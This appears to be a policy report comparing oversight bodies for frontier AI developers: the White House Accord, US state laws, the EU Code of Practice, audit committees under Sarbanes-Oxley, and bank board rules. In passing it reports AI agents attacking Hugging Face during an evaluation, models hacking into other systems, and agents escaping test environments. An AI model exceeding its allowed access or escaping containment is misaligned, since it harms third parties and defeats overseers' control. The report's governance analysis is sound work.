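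The trust's publicly known acts are appointments, so there is little evidence of how it would behave in a conflict. Trustees advise top management on critical decisions, including those about AI risks, but useful advice may never become public. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Gadinis expects the share sale to help outsiders judge, because a listed company must disclose more and answer investors' questions.

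### What other developers have published

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety policies on governance and on how the companies identify, analyse and treat risks. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Because they scored documents rather than conduct, a company with a zero for internal audit may still have auditors, but its safety framework gives them no clear role.

Anthropic was among the developers that scored low on board committees. According to The Standard, its share-sale filing now lists a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators, as thezvi notes. Both steps would address gaps the study found, although a committee's name and membership are little evidence of its powers.

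Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind relies on internal bodies to review and approve a response plan when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. These bodies include an AGI Safety Council, led by company co-founder Shane Legg, and a Responsibility and Safety Council, which the company's chief operating officer co-chaired. The councils can bring expertise from outside the team that built a model, but their leaders are part of management.

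Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) leaves the final decision on deploying a high-risk model to executive officers or their delegates. It also places the process under internal audit and board oversight, which helps explain why Microsoft had the study's highest audit score. Employees can report concerns anonymously. Auditors could check whether the executives followed the process, but the framework does not give auditors a vote on whether to deploy the model.

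Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) describes a similar chain. Research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines joining as needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or demands further safeguards. The company's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on its social networks, has no part in this process.

In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI proposed "risk owners", people responsible for particular dangers such as cyberattacks. This makes it clearer who should act on a warning, but a risk owner is still part of the organisation that needs checking. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose share sale concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A board committee there would need protection from a controlling shareholder as well as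 from managers.

These four developers' published procedures leave most release decisions to management. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. Such a law would cover companies like xAI, but it would need a wider scope to cover Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are not start-ups.

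### The seven questions for the trust

The trustees appoint their own successors, which keeps the choice away from executives as long as "consultation" does not become approval. But a weak group of trustees could keep choosing people like themselves, with no outside authority involved in the choice.

One-year terms let the other four trustees quickly replace a colleague who is ineffective, but also one who merely dissents. Founders and employees cannot vote a trustee out in an ordinary shareholder election, but their power to overrule the trust matters more.

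The bar on equity removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a formal rule on outside ties would also have to consider a trustee's employer. Some trustees have led nonprofit organisations, which might hope for donations from Anthropic founders who have pledged to give away most of their wealth. There is no evidence that this has influenced a decision, but a disclosure rule would impose little burden.

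Trustees' pay is a smaller concern than pay at a body whose members own shares. It matters more whether managers could cut a trustee's fee or refuse to fund an inquiry. A budget fixed in advance and outside management's control would prevent both.

The trust's weakest point seems to be its access to information. Trustees have a right to notice of major corporate changes, but these may not include a failed safety test. The chair of OpenAI's SSC can attend every meeting of the company's board. Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust mentions no comparable right for trustees, so they may depend on what directors and managers choose to tell them.

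That description does not mention staff either. The current trustees have experience in health, security, law, economics and physics, but the five of them work part-time and would need technical help to question a model's test results. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

The board, not the trust, can stop a release or a training run. The trustees' influence therefore depends on whether the directors they chose are willing to use that power and can win a fourth director's vote.

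## The White House Accord and the AI laws of 2025 and 2026

On 29 September 2026, the federal government asked six companies at once for an independent committee of the board. Earlier, Anthropic had designed its own trust and OpenAI had negotiated its committee's powers with two states. President Trump and an executive from each of the six companies, which did not include Microsoft, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

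The Accord is a single page of text with a page of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
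3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the results.

The board committee's two tasks are to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and to ensure that someone fixes the problems they identify. These reporting lines could matter a good deal if companies take them seriously. A committee that regularly heard from such teams would have had a better chance of questioning the decision by OpenAI's responders to let the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack continue.

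Mascellino notes that the clause on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed such incidents. So the Accord was partly a response to accidents, although it binds companies that reported none equally.

### What "independent" leaves open

The Accord does not define what makes a committee independent. On the strictest reading, every member would be an independent director with no business ties to the company. On a looser one, the committee would only have to be separate from the managers who run the controls, so a founder or a large customer's chief executive could sit on it. A company could adopt either reading and claim to have kept its promise.

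The Accord does not answer most of the seven questions about independence. The committee receives the auditors' reports, which gives it a claim to information. But the Accord has no terms on who picks the members, who can remove them, which ties disqualify them, what they earn or whether they have staff. The board would normally choose the members. At Meta and at xAI's owner, SpaceX, the chief executive is a founder who holds most of the shareholder votes that elect the board, so a committee could be formally independent of the chief executive even though that person controls who sits on the board that appoints it.

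The committee's power is also unclear. Suppose an auditor reports that agents can escape a test environment, and managers reply that they will fix the flaw in three months but want to keep testing until then. The committee should "ensure" a fix, but the Accord doesn't settle whether it can halt the tests in the meantime. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, the signatories did not agree on how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

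The external auditor raises similar problems. According to Mondaq, the Accord sets no qualifications, independence standards, test methods or reporting rules for auditors, and companies need not publish the results. A company can therefore choose and pay its own evaluator and summarise the findings itself. According to the commentary, the design still has value because a duty to have working controls and independent tests may age better than detailed technical rules for a fast-changing technology. This is a good argument for leaving test methods open but a weaker one for leaving independence open, since conflicts of interest change much more slowly than AI models do.

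The Accord has no enforcement either, as it creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories did accept that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into laws or regulations. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could use those meetings to agree on a common definition of independence, but the companies would then be setting the standard they have to meet. Such meetings also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, raises antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to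 slow AI development.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it with Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out that nothing the administration had released by then gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord.

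The Force took on a limited role at its first meeting, on 15 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that it created a working group on implementing the Accord, led by Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Clayton described its job as making sure companies carry out the Accord and staying in dialogue with them. He said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

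Those agencies enforce existing laws, and breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal, but the FTC can sue companies that deceive the public. A signatory that advertised an independent safety committee and then filled it with executives might face such a case, though it would have an obvious defence because "independent" is not defined. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. Its tasks include guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Such guidance could eventually give companies a reason to strengthen their oversight bodies, if prosecutors imposed harsher terms on companies with weak oversight.

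Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the Force also used its first meeting to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three subjects, including "model control and accountability". Michael's committee is to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the Force's warning to the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The White House said, though, that the Force discussed no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

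Incident reports would help an outside authority decide when to ask for stronger oversight. The government would also need people who can judge them, and its testing centre is small. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press (AP) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political appointees could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

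### Dates, but no named committees

Officials met representatives of all six companies on 3 December and set dates for parts of the Accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, gives the White House's account.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
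| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The promise about the committee is the weakest of these. The companies agreed to hire an auditor, but they will only "aim" to have the committee meet. The first meeting also need only review whether the company is complying with the Accord, although the Accord gives the committee the broader job of ensuring that problems get fixed.

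Another problem is that an auditor hired by the end of December could start work a month before the committee first meets, so managers may choose the auditor who will assess their own controls. The auditor might also start before the company has settled the minimum standards to audit against. A committee could easily fix both problems by reviewing the contract at its first meeting and replacing the auditor if necessary, but the companies have not promised it that right.

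No signatory appears to have publicly named a committee under the Accord by early December, and none appears in the White House's reported account. Two companies have obvious candidates. OpenAI has the SSC, though it belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the company's, and the MOU does not require SSC members to be independent directors. Anthropic has the two-member safety and risk committee listed in its share-sale filing. If the companies relabelled these committees, the Accord would have changed little at either. The Accord could do more at signatories that have no board committee for AI safety.

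The Force may not last long enough to check. It set itself up for 120 days, which end on 12 February 2027 if counted from the first meeting, less than two weeks after the committees are due to meet. Trump could extend it or give the job to another office, but so far he has not publicly done either.

### California and New York require disclosure

California and New York have laws that bind the largest developers, with penalties that the Accord lacks. Both require disclosure of governance, not independence.

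California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

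A developer could satisfy the governance clause by explaining that a group of executives reviews every release. It would not need a board committee, an internal audit unit or anyone from outside the company. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

Disclosure still constrains developers somewhat, because a developer must comply with its own framework. If a company writes that a committee of independent directors approves each release, and then releases a model without asking the committee, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can also sue over materially false statements about how the company follows its framework. But this liability gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. A company can also weaken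 its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

SB 53 comes closest to regulating a board in its whistleblower rules. A large developer must give employees who work on safety an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share the report with that person. Directors therefore do not have to rely entirely on managers' summaries to learn about these dangers, although the law does not oblige them to act on the reports.

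New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators passed a different version in 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the act also creates a specialised office to oversee developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law requires the people who check a developer's safety decisions to be independent of its managers.

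The penalties are small relative to the covered companies' revenue. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Neither statute lists changes to a company's board or committees as a remedy. Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on older laws.

### Illinois and California turn to auditors

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require outside audits from 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Most of the recent state AI laws concern transparency plans and incident reports, and Crowell & Moring's description of them singles out Illinois for requiring safety audits.

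An outside audit can reveal a failure that a developer's published framework would not show. For instance, an auditor could compare a company's promise to review dangerous tests with the records of what staff did. But if the report goes only to the executive whose team failed the audit, that executive can dispute it, delay the repair or suppress the report. The Accord addresses this by sending audit reports to a board committee, and an audit law without this step would be weaker.

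In October 2026 California enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. The bills began in 2025 with different designs. SB 813 would originally have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

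The Accord lets each company decide who counts as an auditor. Validating auditors could help with this gap, because a public list of validated auditors would make it harder to hire a friendly consultant with no relevant skills. A list alone would not remove the conflict of interest for a qualified auditor who hopes for next year's contract, and it would not affect who sits on a developer's board.

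### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU has the most detailed text on internal oversight, but it is in a voluntary code attached to a binding law, the EU AI Act. The Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. It presumes that a model has the high capabilities that lead to this label if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, but the Act itself does not require them to set up a board committee.

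The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet those duties. Its Safety and Security chapter asks signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, and separates four kinds of responsibility:

- Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces risk goes to the board in its supervisory role or to "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)". The supervisory role is the one in which directors check managers rather than run the business.
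- Ownership of the risks goes to executives who run activities such as research and product development.
- Support and monitoring goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those activities.
- Assurance, meaning a check on whether the whole process is adequate, goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the supervisory board or other independent body.

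This is close to the three lines model, with a board above it. A signatory that assigns oversight to a specific board committee, such as risk or audit, and fills the other roles as described can presume that it has met the commitment. Smaller companies may assign oversight to a single board member. Under the chapter, signatories also commit to providing enough staff, money, information and computing power for these roles. Information and staff are two of the seven questions, and most of the American texts don't address them.

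The Code is vague about independence. It does not limit shareholdings, business ties or recent employment for members of an "independent body". Its clearest rule on separation bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or products. This is useful because it separates the person who challenges a launch from the person who wants it. But that executive still reports to the chief executive, and so belongs to the second line.

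OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet its legal duties under the Act and show by other means that it does, but it need not copy the Code's governance structure.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern the model and its risks. The Act does not expressly let the Commission order a new committee or remove a director, though the Commission might argue that a provider cannot manage risk properly without a stronger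 oversight body.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is covered | Oversight required | Independence required | What an authority can do after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Board committee, internal team, outside auditor | Committee and auditor "independent", undefined | Nothing under the Accord itself |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No set body; must publish governance practices | None; disclosure only | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
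| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same two thresholds | No set body; must publish a safety framework | None; disclosure only | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above $500 million in revenue | Outside audit from 2028 | Auditor comes from outside the company | No audits due before 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | State process for validating auditors | Concerns auditors, not boards | Enacted in October 2026; no record yet |
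| EU AI Act | Providers of systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations | No set body | None for internal bodies | Demand fixes, restrict or withdraw a model, fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign | Board committee or other independent body, plus assurance | "Independent" undefined; risk executive kept apart from research and products | Use the AI Act's powers |

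Only the Accord and the EU Code call for a standing body above management, and both are voluntary. The binding laws carry penalties but mostly let the developer choose the body. A legislature could combine the two approaches by making the Accord's committee compulsory and defining who may sit on it. The Accord's sentence about future laws seems to invite this.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, could do part of this. It shares several of the Accord's principles, including strong corporate governance and independent outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been reworking the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her new version would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.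 It would override only less strict state laws, so a state could keep a tougher rule on audits or boards. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, which improves the bill's chances there, but Trump has so far rejected federal regulation of AI and could veto it.

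## Audit committees at listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to two accounting scandals. The act set a legal definition of independence for audit committees at companies listed on US stock exchanges. These board committees oversee financial reporting and the auditors.

Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran. Exchange rules already called for independent members on its audit committee, but they let a paid consultant serve if the board decided that the relationship would not affect the director's judgment. A US Senate subcommittee's report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), found that one committee member, John Wakeham, received $6,000 a month from Enron for consulting. Another member led a cancer centre that took large donations from Enron and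 its chairman. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other work, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting managers.

WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, had found the entries. Cooper reported partly to the finance chief, and when he asked her to postpone the work, she went to the chair of the audit committee. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month after the admission, with three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate.

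### Section 301 and Rule 10A-3

Section 301 of the Act works through the stock exchanges. Mondaq's *SEC adopts new rule on listing standards for audit committees* explains that Section 301 added a provision to the main US securities statute. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) implemented that provision in 2003 with Rule 10A-3. Under the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, exchanges must refuse to list any company that does not comply. A company first gets a chance to correct a defect, but nobody has to prove that it caused harm.

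*Listing standards relating to audit committees*, the text of the rule in the eCFR, requires every committee member to be a director and pass two tests. Under the first, members may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, apart from fees for board and committee work. The ban also covers fees paid to a member's spouse, or to a law firm or investment bank in which the member is a partner. Wakeham would have failed this test regardless of what Enron's board thought of his judgment.

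The second test excludes affiliates, meaning people who control the company or are under its control. Under a safe harbour, the SEC does not treat directors as controlling the company if they are not executives and own no more than 10% of any class of voting shares. That limit is generous at AI developers' current valuations. At Anthropic's offering price, which valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, a 1% stake would have been worth about $11 billion and still been within the limit.

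The fee ban also does not cover a director whose own company is a customer of the company being overseen. The two chief executives of OpenAI customers who joined its boards in July 2026 could therefore pass both federal tests if they had no other ties, though stock exchanges add their own limits on business dealings.

The committee also has powers that managers cannot take back. It hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, settles the auditor's disagreements with management, and receives the auditor's reports directly. It must set up procedures for complaints about accounting, including a confidential and anonymous channel for employees. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them and the auditor whatever the committee decides is appropriate. The MOU gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee no such budget, and the White House Accord does not guarantee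 its committees a say over the auditor.

If a company has no audit committee, the whole board counts as the committee and every director has to pass the independence tests, according to Mondaq's *SEC adopts standards relating to listed company audit committees*. A company therefore cannot avoid the tests by not having a committee. A rule for AI safety committees would need a similar clause.

Rule 10A-3 does leave the choice of directors to whoever controls the shareholder vote, as long as each committee member passes the tests.

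### What a listing changes for an AI developer

Newly listed companies get a year to comply in full. They need at least one independent audit committee member when the registration of their shares takes effect, a majority after 90 days, and a fully independent committee after a year. A company that uses this phase-in must disclose it and assess whether it weakens the committee's ability to act independently.

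Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Registrations usually take effect at about the time a company prices its shares, so Anthropic would need an independent majority by about mid-February 2027 and a fully independent committee by about November 2027, if it does not have one already. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so its 90 days to reach an independent majority are over. OpenAI would come under the same rule if it listed. The MOU already requires the company's audit and risk committee to consist of independent directors, but defines independence more loosely.

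Rule 10A-3 does not exempt controlled companies, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as one. Daniela Amodei can sit on its nominating committee, but as a paid executive she could not stay on the audit committee beyond the phase-in, even though the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. Congress and the SEC have thus set a minimum standard for one committee that even a controlling owner must accept, and a safety rule could do the same.

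The minimum covers only accounts, however, so an AI developer could satisfy it without any independent director looking at a safety test. The complaints procedure deals with accounting and auditing, so it would usually not cover an engineer's report that managers had skipped a dangerous-capability test. Anthropic's separate safety and risk committee currently has two outside directors, but Rule 10A-3 would not stop the board from replacing them with executives.

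A legislature could assign AI safety to the audit committee, which already has the budget and the powers, but a second committee with the same legal protections looks like the better option. Anthropic's audit committee, for example, will have plenty of financial work. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Directors who can judge those commitments may not be the right people to judge whether AI agents can escape a test environment.

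### Do independent audit committees work?

Researchers usually look for signs that managers have manipulated earnings, such as abnormal accruals, the part of the gap between reported profit and cash flow that a company's ordinary business does not explain. In *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, April Klein (2002) examined 692 yearly observations of large US companies from the early 1990s. Companies with more independent audit committees had smaller abnormal accruals. The difference was greatest between companies with and without a majority of independent members on the committee. Klein found no significant further benefit from making every member independent, which Congress required in 2002.

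Studies differ on whether companies with independent audit committees are less likely to restate, or correct, their published accounts. In *Audit committee characteristics and restatements* (2004), Abbott, Parker and Peters compared 88 companies that restated their results between 1991 and 1999 with similar companies that did not, and found that restatements were less common where the committee was independent and met often. In *Corporate governance and accounting scandals* (2005), Agrawal and Chadha made a similar comparison for 159 companies that restated in 2000 or 2001 and found no relation between restatements and the independence of the board or the audit committee.

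Both studies did find fewer restatements at companies with a financial expert on the committee (for Agrawal and Chadha, an independent expert on the board or the committee). The evidence for expertise therefore seems more consistent than the evidence for independence alone. All three studies share the weakness that honest managers may be more willing to appoint independent directors, in which case the committee would be a sign of good accounts rather than a cause of them.

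*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) gets around this problem by using the new rules, which forced some companies to add outside directors while others already complied. The change therefore did not simply reflect what managers wanted. Adding outsiders had little effect on performance on average, but performance improved where outsiders could easily learn the business and worsened where learning it was hard. The researchers judged this difficulty by how many financial analysts followed a company, how much their profit forecasts differed and how wrong the forecasts turned out to be.

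A frontier developer is probably a hard business for outsiders to learn, since its methods are secret and its products change within months. The finding is therefore a reason not to fill a safety committee with distinguished outsiders and leave them without support. It is less clear that outsiders would do harm there, because the study measured financial performance, and a committee that blocked a profitable but dangerous release would count as a failure. Forecast errors are also a poor guide to how difficult a safety test is to understand. Still, the result strengthens the case for giving outside members staff, expert advisers and direct access to test records, all of which make the business easier to learn.

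Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, rejects the independence mandate. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she argues that Congress legislated in a panic shortly before an election and adopted reforms that advocates had been promoting for years. She also argues that most of the available research did not show that fully independent audit committees prevent misstatements or improve performance. She would let companies opt out of the mandate. Prentice and Spence replied in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance: How Wise Is the Received Wisdom?* (2007) that she had underrated both the evidence for the reforms and the thought that went into them.

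Klein's result supports Romano's position on full independence, but her position on an independent majority is weaker. Her remedy is also poorly suited to AI safety. Investors lose money when accounts are false, so they have a reason to pay less for a company that opts out of good oversight. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on another company and its customers. A developer's investors have much less reason to insist that it prevent such losses.

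### Internal audit and compliance reviews for AI developers

Cooper's internal audit team at WorldCom had enough access to find a fraud that the outside auditor had missed. Schuett proposed such teams for frontier developers in a 2023 article. He cites studies that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and better fraud prevention, and one that found that internal audits of IT can improve information security. None of these studies examined a frontier developer, and the associations may exist because careful companies are more likely to invest in audit. Schuett also warns that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice.

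Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that a developer has to decide which risks its auditors cover, whether they are employees or contractors, how often they report and what they may see. The developer can choose from three levels of risk coverage.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost |
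|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, reliability of tests and filters | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, who can override, how warnings move up | Slowly | Low |

Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Much of the work in system and governance audits is familiar to existing auditors, and the failures before the Hugging Face attack were largely at those two levels. A system audit could have tested whether agents were really isolated and whether the usual monitoring was running. A governance audit could have checked who had the authority to resume testing on 7 July and whether anyone had to tell the board.

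Gomez and colleagues favour having an employee head the unit and bring in outside specialists. The head can see secrets that the company would not show a contractor, while the specialists bring skills and some distance from management. How often to audit is harder to settle. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases between visits. Continuous auditing would catch more, but it would take up the time of the safety teams it is supposed to help.

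Internal auditors report to the board, so the public has to trust the company's account of what they found. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that an outside party check whether a developer follows its own published safety policy. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews. Employees may behave better if they expect a review, and may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their superiors.

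The proposal covers a wide range of reviews. In the minimal version, one of the four largest accounting firms reads documents such as policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't hold back any release until the result is in. In the most thorough version, accountants work with technical experts, interview staff and inspect logs and code. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A developer could call either one an independent review. Reviewers following the minimal version would probably have found nothing wrong at OpenAI in June 2026, because the problem was what staff did rather than how the company was organised on paper.

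Reviewers with deeper access could leak model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or details of security systems. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties of all kinds caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest logging which files reviewers open and keeping sensitive documents in supervised rooms, as other industries do. Cost is a harder problem for small developers, because part of it stays the same however narrow the review is.

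### Auditing without agreed standards

Managers and financial auditors can argue about how an accounting standard applies, but neither sets the standard. AI safety has few such standards. Gomez and colleagues call its standards and evaluation methods "nascent". An auditor who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can point to test results, but there is often no agreement on which results are unacceptable.

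Compliance reviews avoid this difficulty by using the developer's own policy as the standard. That makes some questions easy to answer. For example, OpenAI had promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, and a reviewer could have asked for the record. But a company could pass every review by promising very little. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the policy and how the company carries it out are good enough to control the risk. Until there are agreed standards, judgments of adequacy will depend heavily on who makes them, which is a reason for stricter rules on the reviewer's independence.

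Enron's auditor had agreed standards to follow and still approved the company's accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set rules for audit committees, created a public board to inspect accounting firms, and barred those firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. No comparable national body inspects evaluators of AI models, although California's new process for validating AI auditors is a start.

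The powers in Rule 10A-3 could be extended to AI safety committees now, because they do not depend on a mature science of measurement. A safety committee can choose the evaluator, set the fee, receive the report before managers edit it, and hire a second expert if the first seems too friendly to the developer. The annual accounting timetable transfers less well. A company can correct last year's accounts, even though investors may already have lost money, but a developer cannot recall model weights that other people have downloaded. Safety reviews would therefore have to happen before irreversible steps such as releasing weights, as well as once a year.

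## Bank boards and their supervisors

Rule 10A-3 sets the same basic tests for listed companies of every size, but US banking law requires more of a bank's board as the bank grows and lets supervisors add requirements when they find problems. The government has a direct interest in how banks are run because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors, up to a limit, when a bank fails. The FDIC shares supervision with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Reserve, which oversees some state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks.

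### Audit committees by size

In 1991, after a wave of bank failures, Congress required larger banks to have independent audit committees and left the FDIC to decide which banks count as large. The FDIC set the size thresholds in rules called Part 363 and raised most of them on 1 January 2026, as the FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* explains. The current requirements are in eCFR's *§ 363.5 Audit committees*.

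| Total assets since 2026 | Total assets before 2026 | Who sits on the audit committee |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to under $5 billion | $500 million to under $1 billion | Only outside directors, a majority of them independent of management |
| $5 billion or more | $1 billion or more | Only outside directors, all independent of management |
| More than $5 billion | More than $3 billion | As above, with banking or financial expertise, access to its own lawyers and no large customers |

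An outside director is one who does not work for the bank and did not in the previous fiscal year. The test for independence from management is stricter. Under the FDIC's guidelines, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 363*, a director fails if he or she advised the bank within the last three years, or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period for work other than board service. A director also fails if his or her spouse, parent, child or sibling is an executive of the bank. A listed bank may use its stock exchange's definition instead.

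The bank's own board applies these tests, so the judgment stays inside the company, as it does at OpenAI. But according to the eCFR, the board must adopt written criteria, review each member every year and record its reasons in the minutes. A bank examiner can read the minutes and challenge a weak reason.

The ban on large customers serving on the audit committee addresses a conflict of interest that Rule 10A-3 does not. A large customer is one whose departure would probably do material harm to the bank. Managers might hesitate to question a loan to such a customer, and so might a committee that included the customer's chief executive.

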